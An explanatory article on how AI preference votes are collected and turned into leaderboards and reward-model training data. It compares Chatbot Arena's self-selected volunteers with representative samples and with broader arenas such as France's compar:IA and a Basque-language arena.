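# Who votes in AI preference datasets: volunteer arenas and representative samples

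## How votes become rankings and training data, and what a representative sample is

A preference dataset contains prompts, two or more AI answers to each prompt, and people's judgements about which answer is better. Companies and researchers use these datasets to compare and train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the judgements come from volunteers who vote on a public website. Others come from groups that researchers recruited to resemble a population, such as the adults of one country. People want different things from an AI answer, so which of two models ranks higher can depend on who took part.

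### The vote

A preference vote is one person's judgement that one AI answer is better than another, or that the two tie. The best-known source of these votes is Chatbot Arena, a website that began collecting them in April 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Public sites that work this way are known as arenas. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks for a comparison instead of a mark out of ten because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard, and easier to ask each of them which answer they like better.

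A vote of this kind is relative. The winning answer only has to beat the alternative on the screen and may still be wrong, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Alongside the buttons for A, B and a tie, Arena has one button with an absolute meaning, "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used it to test how steady voters' standards are, drawing on 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that period. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner did not change. Voters became harder to please but kept choosing the same winners, which is a good reason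 to collect comparisons. However, this evidence is about Arena's own voters, and a different group could prefer the other model just as steadily.

### From votes to a ranking

To turn a pile of votes into a ranking, Arena and most similar sites use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assigns one strength score to each competitor. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

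P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives A a chance of about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, because only the difference between scores matters. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler idea, in which each competitor has a positive strength and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score gives the formula above.

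A computer estimates the scores by searching for those that would make the actual votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins a share w of the votes, then a − b = ln(w / (1 − w)). With fifty models, the scores have to fit all the pairs at once, and the formula also predicts results for pairs that few voters saw. Ties count as half a win for each side. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) follows that convention in its analysis of Arena's data and leaves out the "both are bad" votes, which contain no information about order.

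Leaderboards usually print these scores in the style of Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. The conversion is

Elo gap = 400 × log10(w / (1 − w))

which is the same as multiplying a − b by about 174. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. Arena also adds 1,000 to every score and calls the whole conversion "purely cosmetic".

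At first the site used Elo's updating rule as well as its scale. That rule changes both ratings after every game, which gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, who improve and decline, but most language models don't change after release, and the site had its full history of votes. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, therefore switched to Bradley–Terry, as it explained in its blog post *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

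The gaps at the top of a leaderboard tend to be small. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its ranking software, includes a sample ranking of models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1,124 points (95% confidence interval about 1,118 to 1,131), and the tenth model had 1,061. A gap of 63 points means the first model would beat the tenth in about 59 votes out of 100.

The formula has no term for the voter. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it is ranked, and the calculation reweights votes so that scores "remain unbiased" however often the site shows each model. This corrects for which models are compared, but it doesn't account for who votes. A single Bradley–Terry fit treats differences between users as noise around one shared ranking, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for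 Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). This is harmless if voters share a ranking and merely make mistakes. But if groups of voters want different things, the result is a compromise, and Moondra and colleagues warn that the larger group can dominate it.

### From votes to training data

The other use of a preference vote is to train a reward model, which is itself a language model with its last step altered so that it outputs a single number: how good an answer is. Each training example consists of a prompt, the answer that a person chose and the answer that the person rejected. The reward model scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into a predicted chance that a person would make that choice. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of that chance:

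loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of chosen − score of rejected))) )

The loss is 0.69 when both answers score equally, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss. Developers then have the language model they want to improve write answers, score them with the reward model, and train the language model towards answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

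The method in its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a paper on training simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked closer to the goal. With 700 of these choices, the robots performed nearly as well as they did when trained on the true reward. The researchers fitted their reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula and compared differences in reward to differences in Elo points. They allowed for human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, but they did not account for lasting disagreement between people.

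A ranking covers a fixed list of models, whereas a reward model can score any answer to any prompt, including prompts that no voter wrote. Whatever the voters had in common therefore has a wider effect in training than on a leaderboard. The two uses also often draw on different people. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that companies also ask ordinary users to compare two answers, sometimes for training and sometimes only for evaluation. The two uses can overlap, because Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models with the companies that make them, to help improve those models.

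### What a sample stands for

The target population is the group of people whose preferences a dataset should represent. For a hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients, it is those patients. Votes need a target population whether they are used for rankings or as training data. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) treats users as drawn from a distribution D, and sampling from D is the only way to learn their preferences for a leaderboard. If D changes, the correct ranking may change too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires a reference group for claims about training, because the choice of group determines whose preferences a developer is modelling and what the developer has to measure to support the claim.

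Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, so those who do may differ from those who don't. A programmer who hears about a voting site from colleagues may cast fifty votes there, while a retired farmer who has never heard of it casts none. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on the French government's arena, lists self-selection among the known limitations of the arena's leaderboard.

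Researchers who recruit people can set the make-up of the group in advance. A census-matched sample has the same proportions as a national census on chosen traits, such as age. If 20% of adults in the census are over 65, then 200 people in a sample of 1,000 are over 65. In a stratified sample, researchers recruit a set number of people from each group. They might take 300 people from each of four age bands, even though the bands differ in size, so that they have enough people in each band to compare them.

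In post-stratification, the researcher calculates a result for each group after the votes are collected, then combines the results, weighting each by the group's share of the target population. If women cast 30% of the votes but make up half of the target population, their result gets half the weight. Survey researchers have long used this technique, and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) adapts it to ratings of language models.

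### Random samples and filled quotas

A sample called "representative" may be a random sample or a quota sample. A random sample starts from a list that includes nearly everyone. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* describes the usual American version, the probability-based panel. Recruiters draw home addresses or telephone numbers at random, so they know each one's chance of selection. A quota sample starts from people who are already available. The researcher goes to an online panel, whose members signed up to answer questions for rewards, and accepts people until each age band and ethnic group is full. The finished sample can match the census exactly on those traits, but everyone in it chose to join the panel, and the quota does not make them resemble people of the same age and ethnicity who would never join.

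Pew Research Center (2023), in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, compared three panels of the random kind with three opt-in samples, using one questionnaire given to a total of 29,937 US adults in the summer of 2021. Across 28 benchmarks drawn from high-quality government figures, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The opt-in error varied with age, from 2.6 points for people aged 65 and over to 11.2 for those aged 18 to 29.

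Much of that error probably came from respondents who answered dishonestly. Between 6% and 9% of the opt-in respondents claimed to have received three or four kinds of government benefit in the previous year, compared with 0.1% of US adults in official data. Pew Research Center suspects that the same people also misstate their age and ethnicity. If so, a quota for young adults will include some people who are not young adults.

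These numbers do not apply directly to AI preferences, because they concern facts such as benefit receipt, for which there is a true figure to compare against. Someone who clicks at random between two AI answers pulls the result towards 50–50, which narrows a lead but does not reverse it. Random panels also involve self-selection. Recruiters know the chance of selecting an address, but not the chance that the person living there will agree to join, and Pew's own researchers say that such panels contain too many politically and civically engaged people. Enns and Marshall (2026) go further in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, arguing that random sampling is no longer a useful sign of accuracy. They work for a survey firm that sells both kinds of sample, so they have a stake in this. Still, knowing whether a sample was random is not enough to judge its quality.

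### How a change of voters reverses a result

Suppose that one model writes answer T and its rival writes answer U. Technical users prefer T 70% of the time, and other users prefer T 30% of the time. If technical users make up 80% of the voter pool, T's share of the votes is

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62

and T's model leads by 400 × log10(0.62 / 0.38), or about 85 Elo points. If technical users make up 20% of the pool, T's share is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.38, and T's model trails by about 85 points. No one has changed their mind. Only the mix has changed.

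| Technical users' share of the votes | T's share of the votes | T's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | +147 |
| 80% | 62% | +85 |
| 60% | 54% | +28 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 38% | −85 |
| 0% | 30% | −147 |

Eighty-five points is more than the gap between first and tenth place in the sample ranking from LMArena. A reward model trained on the same votes would show the same reversal, with T ahead by 0.49 in one pool and behind by 0.49 in the other. Collecting ten times as many votes from the same pool would make the 62% figure more precise but would not change it.

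A group's influence depends on its share of votes rather than its share of people. Arena's *FAQ* invites visitors to vote as often as they like. If fifty technical users vote four times each and fifty other users vote once each, the technical users are half the voters but cast 80% of the votes.

How far a pool misses its target depends on two quantities multiplied together:

error in T's share = (technical share of pool − technical share of target) × (technical users' preference for T − other users' preference for T)

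With a pool that is 80% technical and a target that is 20% technical, the error is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percentage points, which is the difference between 38% and 62%. If either factor is zero, there is no error and therefore no reversal. Volunteers who are very different from the public still give the right answer if both groups prefer T equally often. A pool whose groups disagree sharply also gives the right answer if it contains them in the same proportions as the target.

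Even the two together may not be enough to flip the order. If technical users prefer T 70% of the time and others 60%, T wins under every possible mix, with a lead between about 70 and 147 points. The order flips only when the groups fall on opposite sides of 50% and the pool and the target fall on opposite sides of the break-even mix, which is half and half in the table.

The formula also implies that recruiters have to match the population on traits that affect votes, such as technical background. A sample can match the census exactly on age and ethnicity and still contain four times as many technical users as it should, if technical people are more willing to join online panels. Post-stratification would fully correct the example, because weighting the 70% and the 30% by 20 to 80 gives 38%. But it requires a record of which voters are technical, and technical users in the pool must vote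 the same way as those outside it would.

LMSYS ran into this problem in 2023, when its ratings put the March version of GPT-4 at 1,201 points and the June version at 1,152, though many people expected a newer version to be at least as good. The site had replaced one with the other at the end of June, so the two had faced different voters. LMSYS first suggested that its users, or what they asked and how they voted, had changed around July. To test this, it put the March version back on the site. After 1,000 new votes, that version was still winning about as often as before, which is evidence against a change of voters as the cause. LMSYS had to collect new votes because it could not settle the question from its records. According to Chen and colleagues, the vote log it later released contains the language of each prompt and a scrambled form of the voter's network address, but nothing about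 the voter's age, country or work.

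## Chatbot Arena: volunteers about whom little is recorded

Arena describes its votes as the world's largest human-preference dataset for evaluating AI. The published votes contain no personal details about the voters, so the only evidence of who they are is indirect, such as the languages they write in, the questions they ask and how often they come back.

### From research project to company

The site began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and got its own web address, lmarena.ai, in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said a separate platform would give the project more independence. In the spring of 2025 the team turned the site, by then known as LMArena, into a company with $100 million from investors. That September the company began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. It renamed itself Arena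 in January 2026, and by June its revenue was running at $100 million a year.

Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries when it changed its name. Five months later, Arena's *$100M in eight months* reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. These totals are hard to compare with earlier ones because they cover more than text. LMArena had counted 50 million votes by January 2026, including votes on images, video, web search and web development. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), an economist's study of the site's text votes, put the number of pairwise votes at just over 4.2 million in October 2025, presumably on a narrower count.

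The figure of 150 countries also doesn't show how users are distributed among them. It would be the same if 99% of users were in one country and a handful were in each of the other 149.

### How a visitor becomes a voter

A vote reaches the public record only after several steps, and some people drop out at each one. Nobody has measured who drops out, so most of what can be said about them is inferred from how the site works.

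LMSYS promoted Arena with leaderboard updates, blog posts, datasets and tweets, and daily votes jumped whenever LMSYS added new models or updated the leaderboard. AI companies also cite their Arena rank when they announce a model. These channels mainly reach people who follow AI news, so someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters and doesn't care which company made it has few chances to hear of Arena.

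People also have to want to use Arena. It offers free access to models that can cost money elsewhere, which probably attracts students and others who would rather not pay for a subscription. In return, visitors agree that the site may publish their conversations. This gives a lawyer with a client's contract or a patient with a worrying test result good reason to go elsewhere, and if they do, Arena collects neither their questions nor their votes.

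Most visitors to the site don't vote. In early 2024 LMSYS counted more than 1 million visitors and about 90,000 voters, or roughly one visitor in eleven. Some of the others probably used only the direct chat, where visitors talk to one chosen model and have nothing to vote on. Arena's totals for June 2026 amount to about one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

Several things could affect who votes after seeing two anonymous answers. Voting reveals the models' names, so people who are curious about them have an extra reason to vote. LMArena also told visitors that there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure, which may have reduced votes from people who can't tell the answers apart. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, raise the possibility that people are more likely to vote when an answer suits their taste. If so,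 a model with a distinctive style could attract votes from people who like that style while others leave without voting. In their analysis, they have to assume that the mix of tastes among voters is the same whichever models appear.

A small number of regulars clearly cast a large share of the votes. Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of network addresses accounted for 22% of the votes they studied. An address only roughly corresponds to a person, since people in an office may share one and one person may use several.

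Arena ignores votes from people who already know which models they are comparing. In 2024 LMSYS also removed conversations that mentioned the names of models or AI companies, because an answer that names its maker is no longer anonymous. Although this rule filters conversations by topic, it will most affect people who like to ask chatbots about other chatbots.

LMSYS also tested a filter for suspicious voters. It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models and flags voters whose choices, taken together, look too unlikely. The test included 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the filter caught 13 of the first group and wrongly flagged one of the second. People with unusual tastes also disagree with earlier voters, so tightening any such filter would remove more of them as well as more pranksters.

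Arena publishes only some of its votes. The log that LMSYS released in August 2024 contains about 1.8 million, and a release covering April to July 2025 contains 135,634. Researchers can follow a returning voter in the older log through the scrambled network address. The 2025 release identifies users only within a single session, so its 115,372 "users" are sessions, and the number of people behind them is unknown.

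### What the published votes reveal

In *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to group Arena's voters and found that the only identifier they could use was the language of the prompt. Language has also been recorded for longer than any other trait.

By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. English accounted for 77% of the conversations and Chinese for 5%, and no other language reached 2%. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, most of them from 2024, English made up about 57%, Chinese 11% and Russian 9%. In the 2025 release English is down to 52.5%, and Polish, which was under 2% about eighteen months earlier, is second, followed by Russian and Chinese.

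Language only roughly indicates where people live, because many programmers in Warsaw or São Paulo write their prompts in English. Arena may also have selected the votes for the 2025 release in a way that changed the mix. But if these figures are roughly right, a ranking from 2025 reflects the votes of a noticeably different group of people than one from the start of 2024.

This matters for the rankings because the language groups disagree about some models. For each pair of models, Khalaf and colleagues calculated the probability that two different language groups would favour opposite models if the groups were drawn at random, with larger groups more likely to be drawn. For the five pairs with the most disagreement, this probability was between 42% and 47%. For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was substantially more popular in the non-English groups than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Thinking,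 which was the stronger model overall.

These are the five most extreme pairs, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical result would flip. They also don't prove that Polish and English speakers want different things, because a model that writes clumsy Polish will lose Polish votes even if both groups have similar tastes. Whatever the cause, the overall rank is a poor guide for a user whose language makes up a small share of the votes.

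The prompts provide a second kind of evidence. Caoui sorted Arena's English prompts by topic with a language model, following a scheme OpenAI had applied to ChatGPT conversations. Coding and mathematics made up 25% of these prompts in the summer of 2024 and 17% in the 2025 release. The corresponding figures for ChatGPT were 12% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Both shares fell, but Arena's went from about twice ChatGPT's to more than three times.

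The topic of a prompt makes a large difference to which model wins. In 2024, LMSYS took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of the time on film recommendations. On the Elo scale, those rates correspond to leads of nearly 590 points and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but the gap is too large for chance to explain. GPT-4 Turbo may well favour answers from GPT-4, a closely related model.

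Caoui found a related pattern in people's own votes. Voters tended to favour models with high scores on coding tests when the prompt was technical, but on prompts about writing or casual conversation, answers from models with high coding scores were slightly less popular, after accounting for other measures of ability. A crowd that asks many technical questions can therefore raise the ranking of a model that is good at code, even if its members judge each answer as anyone else would.

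Voters also differ in what they like. Fradkin and colleagues estimated voters' tastes from about 115,000 English votes. For a voter with average tastes, adding a table to an otherwise identical answer gives it a 54% chance of winning, but 42% of voters would prefer the version without the table. They also estimated that 46% of voters dislike emoji. They treated every vote as if it came from a separate person, so some of this variety may come from the same people wanting different things on different days. But if even half of it reflects lasting differences between people, it matters who votes.

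### How technical are the voters?

Many people describe Arena's voters as technically minded AI enthusiasts. This is plausible, but nobody has published a count. The description goes back to the 2024 paper on the site, in which the founders listed as a limitation that they expected their users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers". This was an expectation rather than a survey result. Caoui writes of researchers, engineers and technically engaged early adopters, also without data on the voters. Arena's FAQ mentions enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions.

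The high share of coding and mathematics prompts fits this picture but doesn't confirm it, because people behave differently when they know they are testing something. A history teacher comparing two anonymous models may well type in a logic puzzle, then go back to ChatGPT for help with a lesson plan. If many visitors do this, they will seem more technical from their prompts than they are.

The closest thing to a measurement of Arena's voters comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open-source chatbot. More than 13,500 people contributed to its dataset by writing prompts and answers and ranking other people's answers. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues surveyed the contributors for *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) and found that about 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. Like Arena's early voters, they were volunteers who had heard about an AI project online in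 its first months.

The 89% figure is not a reliable estimate for Arena. Writing good answers for a chatbot to learn from takes effort and appealed to people who believed in open-source AI, whereas Arena visitors get free answers from leading models and can vote with one click. Contributors also chose whether to fill in the survey. Arena has since grown from tens of thousands of voters to millions of monthly visitors, and such growth usually brings in less devoted people. The survey does show how lopsided a volunteer group can become when nobody controls who joins. A reasonable guess is that Arena's voters in 2023 were younger, more male and more technical than the public, and that they still are, to a lesser and unknown degree.

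### Checking the votes against experts

Even if the crowd is unusual, its votes might still be good. LMSYS tested this in 2024 by drawing 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them and checked facts with a search engine, taking three to five minutes per contest.

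The crowd and the experts agreed on 73% to 83% of contests, depending on the expert and the pair of models. The two experts agreed on 90% of the contests against Llama and 79% of those against GPT-3.5. LMSYS concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality. It attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no correct answer, and most of the remaining gap between the crowd and the experts to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

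Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because GPT-4 Turbo was much the better model in both match-ups. Two people who each pick it more than 80% of the time will often agree, even if they judge the answers by different criteria. The chance figures below are based on each rater's overall rate of choosing GPT-4 Turbo. They assume no ties, so any ties could change them slightly.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance |
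|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% |

With 160 contests, a difference of a few points could easily be luck. In the first row, the crowd and the expert agree about as often as they would by chance, and in the fifth row they agree clearly more often than that. An Arena vote therefore contains some of the information a careful expert would provide, but also a lot of noise.

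Rankings depend on vote totals, and the crowd did better on those. It chose GPT-4 Turbo over Llama in 81% of contests, compared with 87% and 89% for the experts. It chose GPT-4 Turbo over GPT-3.5 in 76%, compared with 83% and 89%. The crowd and the experts put the models in the same order, but the crowd's votes implied smaller leads. The check provides no evidence about models of nearly equal strength, where rankings are most sensitive. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, later reviewed Arena votes and judged them much more harshly.

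The experts were graduate students at the university that created the site, and they had a good deal in common with the voters they were checking. If Arena's voters were mostly hobbyists and researchers, these students were a poor choice for finding out whether other people would vote differently. They also judged prompts that the crowd had written. The study therefore tested how careful Arena's voters were but did not establish whether they were typical of people in general.

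### Voters became harder to please

Chen and colleagues found that voters increasingly chose "both are bad" for the same pairs of unchanged models. Newcomers might have been stricter than the people they replaced, or individual voters might have become stricter. The researchers could test both explanations using the scrambled network addresses.

Individual voters became more likely to reject both answers over time, and later newcomers were more likely to do so than earlier ones. Among 24,508 addresses that appeared over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month when the researchers compared each address only with itself. The rise was 2.30 points a month in cases where the same address had judged the same pair of models more than a month apart. Among first votes, the chance of rejecting both answers rose by 1.25 points for each month later that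 a voter arrived. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both than a newcomer who had judged the same pair in May 2023.

Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Voters also didn't become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model. The researchers think that people gradually get used to better AI, including AI they use outside Arena, and judge older models more harshly as a result. This fits the finding that newcomers were already stricter on their first recorded vote. However, the log doesn't record which other chatbots people used, and it would look the same whether voters had higher standards or read more carefully.

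Voters became stricter while the models improved, so the overall share of contests in which voters rejected both answers changed little, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024.

Voters kept choosing the same winners in 2024 while the mix of languages was shifting, which is reassuring for the ranking. Their choices were less steady in 2023, when the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level, then settled at four to six points below it. There were few votes and few models in those months, so this may not mean much. The steady average for 2024 could also hide gains in some pairs of models and losses in others. Even so, the evidence suggests that a crowd can change in several ways at once without changing the general order of the models.

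### When two votes decide first place

Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen, Dennis Wei and Tamara Broderick, of MIT and IBM, investigated how many votes one would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its winner. In a set of more than 57,000 Arena votes, they found that removing two moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025).

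The researchers found such votes with an approximation that estimates how much each vote affects the result. They removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm that the winner had changed. Trial and error would not have worked, because even for 57 votes the number of possible combinations has more than 190 digits.

Both votes were upsets. In one, a visitor asked how to make Python code that others could install, and preferred the answer of Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model. In the other, a computer science student asked for C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Upsets have a large effect on Bradley–Terry scores because each vote pulls on a model's score during fitting, in proportion to how surprising the result is. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a win pulls its score up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95. A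 loss to an equal opponent pulls it down by only 0.5.

Broderick suspects that many of the influential votes were mistakes. In MIT's *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026), she mentions cases where one answer seemed clearly better but the voter chose the other, perhaps because they misclicked or weren't paying attention. The team suggests asking voters how confident they are. On another platform, which used expert raters and better prompts, the researchers had to remove 83 of 2,575 votes, about 3%, to change the winner.

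That comparison doesn't cleanly show that experts are far more reliable than volunteers. The number of votes needed to change the winner depends heavily on how close the top two models are, and the two platforms had different models at the top. Arena's leaders were two versions of GPT-4 released less than three months apart. They were so close that calling them tied would have been fairer, and swapping them would have made little difference to anyone choosing a chatbot.

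The more worrying implication is that a change in the mix of voters could change the winner. If two votes out of 57,000 can do so, then so could the voters brought in by a post on a popular Polish forum or a mention in a programming newsletter. Arena's confidence intervals account for random variation among the kind of people who already vote there, but not for the arrival of a different group.

### Arena's case for open participation

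Arena sees the openness of its site as a strength. In June 2025, LMArena argued in a statement that unpaid voters take part out of genuine interest, which makes their votes better. It also claimed that the site attracts specialists whom labelling companies could not hire, and who judge answers to their own questions. It said that developers cannot prepare their models for the test because about 70% of each month's prompts are new.

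Each of these points has some merit. Pew Research Center found that paid survey panels attract people who click through for the reward, and Arena offers no such reward. A chemist who asks about a problem from their own laboratory is better placed to judge the answer than a contractor with a list of other people's questions. The same is true of a nurse or a plumber asking about their own work, but the published data don't show how many nurses or plumbers vote. LMArena, which makes the claims about specialists and diversity, also sells evaluations based on these votes. Critics have separately accused it of favouring large AI developers in private testing, which it denies.

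The company also makes an argument about fairness. LMArena wrote that everyone should be able to contribute to the progress of AI, and Arena has since compared its site to a democracy because "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". Anyone with internet access can take part, which is not true of a recruited panel. But elections rely on a list of eligible voters and a limit of one ballot each to represent people, and Arena has neither. Even with both, elections represent people less well when some groups don't vote.

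Arena goes further in its FAQ, telling visitors that "the more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes". But extra votes don't make the leaderboard more representative when they come from the people who already vote most. Arena could ask voters their age, country and occupation to find out how representative they are. Some would decline, and those who answered might differ from the rest, but partial data would still be better than a guess from 2024.

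## compar:IA and SEAL Showdown: volunteer pools built to be broader

compar:IA and SEAL Showdown are attempts to collect votes from beyond Arena's usual crowd. The French government runs compar:IA, whose users mostly write in French and often come through schools. The data company Scale AI runs SEAL Showdown, whose voters already have accounts on its platform for paid AI work. Nobody has to vote on either service, so self-selection remains in both.

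### A French government arena

AI developers train their models mostly on English. French made up 0.16% of the training text for Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, and 1.5% of a large set of chatbot conversations that LMSYS published. According to *compar:IA*, this imbalance makes answers in other languages less fluent, less culturally appropriate and less safe. The Ministry of Culture and DINUM, the French state's digital directorate, wanted to give developers French training data while respecting copyright, so they decided to ask the public for it. The arena opened in October 2024.

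Voting works much as it does on Arena. Visitors don't need an account, but they tick a box to let others reuse the conversation. They can react to single messages as well as vote on the whole conversation. The site then estimates how much electricity each model used.

By February 2026, compar:IA users had submitted more than 600,000 prompts and, by the team's count, more than 250,000 votes. The vote count seems to include reactions to single messages, because compar:IA's home page showed only 226,277 votes four months later. Anyone can download most of this data. The French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* lists about 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions.

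Arena has collected hundreds of times as many votes as compar:IA, but few concern answers in French. On compar:IA, French accounts for 89% of prompts and English for less than 9%. The compar:IA team surveyed people who had requested access to the data, and about a third of the 25 who replied had used it to train models.

### Recruiting through schools

The team promotes compar:IA through workshops, public talks and digital literacy courses. More than 1,400 people have signed up for materials to run a group exercise called *Les Duels de l'IA*, in which participants discuss the models' answers. The largest channel is Pix, a national platform that teaches and certifies digital skills. The team expects more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA through Pix in 2026. If each student voted once, they would add more than six times the total number of votes on the June 2026 counter.

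Classes bring in people whom Arena would probably never reach, because pupils whose teacher opens the site during a lesson did not seek it out and may have no interest in AI. But the teachers who run such lessons are not typical of all teachers, and a pool full of students does not represent France. Science, technology and education account for 32% of the topics on compar:IA, which the team suspects is due to heavy use in schools.

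The compar:IA team acknowledges that its users tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. It thinks outreach through schools and institutions strengthens this tendency, and warns that the votes may not reflect the preferences of people with weaker digital skills. This is the team's judgement, not a measurement, because compar:IA doesn't ask visitors their age, job, education or region. It therefore can't weight the votes to match the French population.

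Even the number of compar:IA voters is unknown, because the site keeps only short-term session identifiers. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025), which maintains a register of open public software, lists "more than 300k users" for the site, a figure the project supplied. The team's paper describes about the same number as unique visitors, many of whom may never have voted.

All of this follows from a reasonable decision to make the site easy to use. The team would have learned more about its voters by requiring an account and a questionnaire, but that would also have driven some of them away, quite possibly those least interested in AI. The team has since suggested optional questions, such as how familiar users are with AI.

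Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral AI, topped the first compar:IA leaderboard in November 2025, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. aivancity, a French school of AI, criticised the ranking as more participatory than rigorous. By June 2026 Mistral models were in second and third place out of 112. Voters don't see the models' names until they have voted, so they can't simply have favoured a French company. Mistral's models may write better French, in which case most French speakers would probably agree with the ranking. Or their style may suit the students and enthusiasts who use the site, and most French speakers might not agree. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* describes the result as the subjective preferences of its users.

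The team is now testing the arena in Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania, and hopes to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language.

### A Basque arena that asked about education

A smaller arena did require its voters to register their level of education and how well they knew the language, in this case Basque. It was part of *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the best way to teach an existing AI model Basque. The arena was open to all Basque speakers for 14 days, and about 1,680 people cast 12,890 votes. Most participants had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke Basque natively or very well.

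Registration made the imbalance visible but did not prevent it. The researchers also offered prizes for activity, which increased participation but attracted people who voted carelessly to win. They used automatic checks and manual review to find and ban these users. This suggests that rewards are not an easy remedy for self-selection, since they can bring in new voters while making the votes worse.

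Voters in the Basque arena also chose separately which answer had better content and which had better Basque. If the two choices conflicted, they answered a third question about overall quality. This let the researchers separate clumsy language from poor content, which a single Arena vote can't do. Their largest model scored 1,083 for its Basque, within the margin of error of GPT-4o's 1,093. Voters preferred GPT-4o mainly for its content, for which it scored 1,183 to the other model's 1,127.

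The results also suggest that a ranking from another language would have been a poor substitute. Models' average scores on Basque tests had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the arena ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match, while their average scores on Spanish tests showed no correlation with it. However, most of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 that differed in how the researchers had trained them on Basque, so knowledge of Basque was bound to matter more than usual. The voters' language might make less difference among leading commercial models, which all write passable Basque.

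### Voting in the middle of a chat

Scale AI, which pays people to produce and check training data for AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Showdown's voters come from Outlier, the platform where Scale organises this work. *A New Era of Outlier* (Zhu, 2024) explains that Scale created the platform to meet a sudden demand for expert knowledge in AI training.

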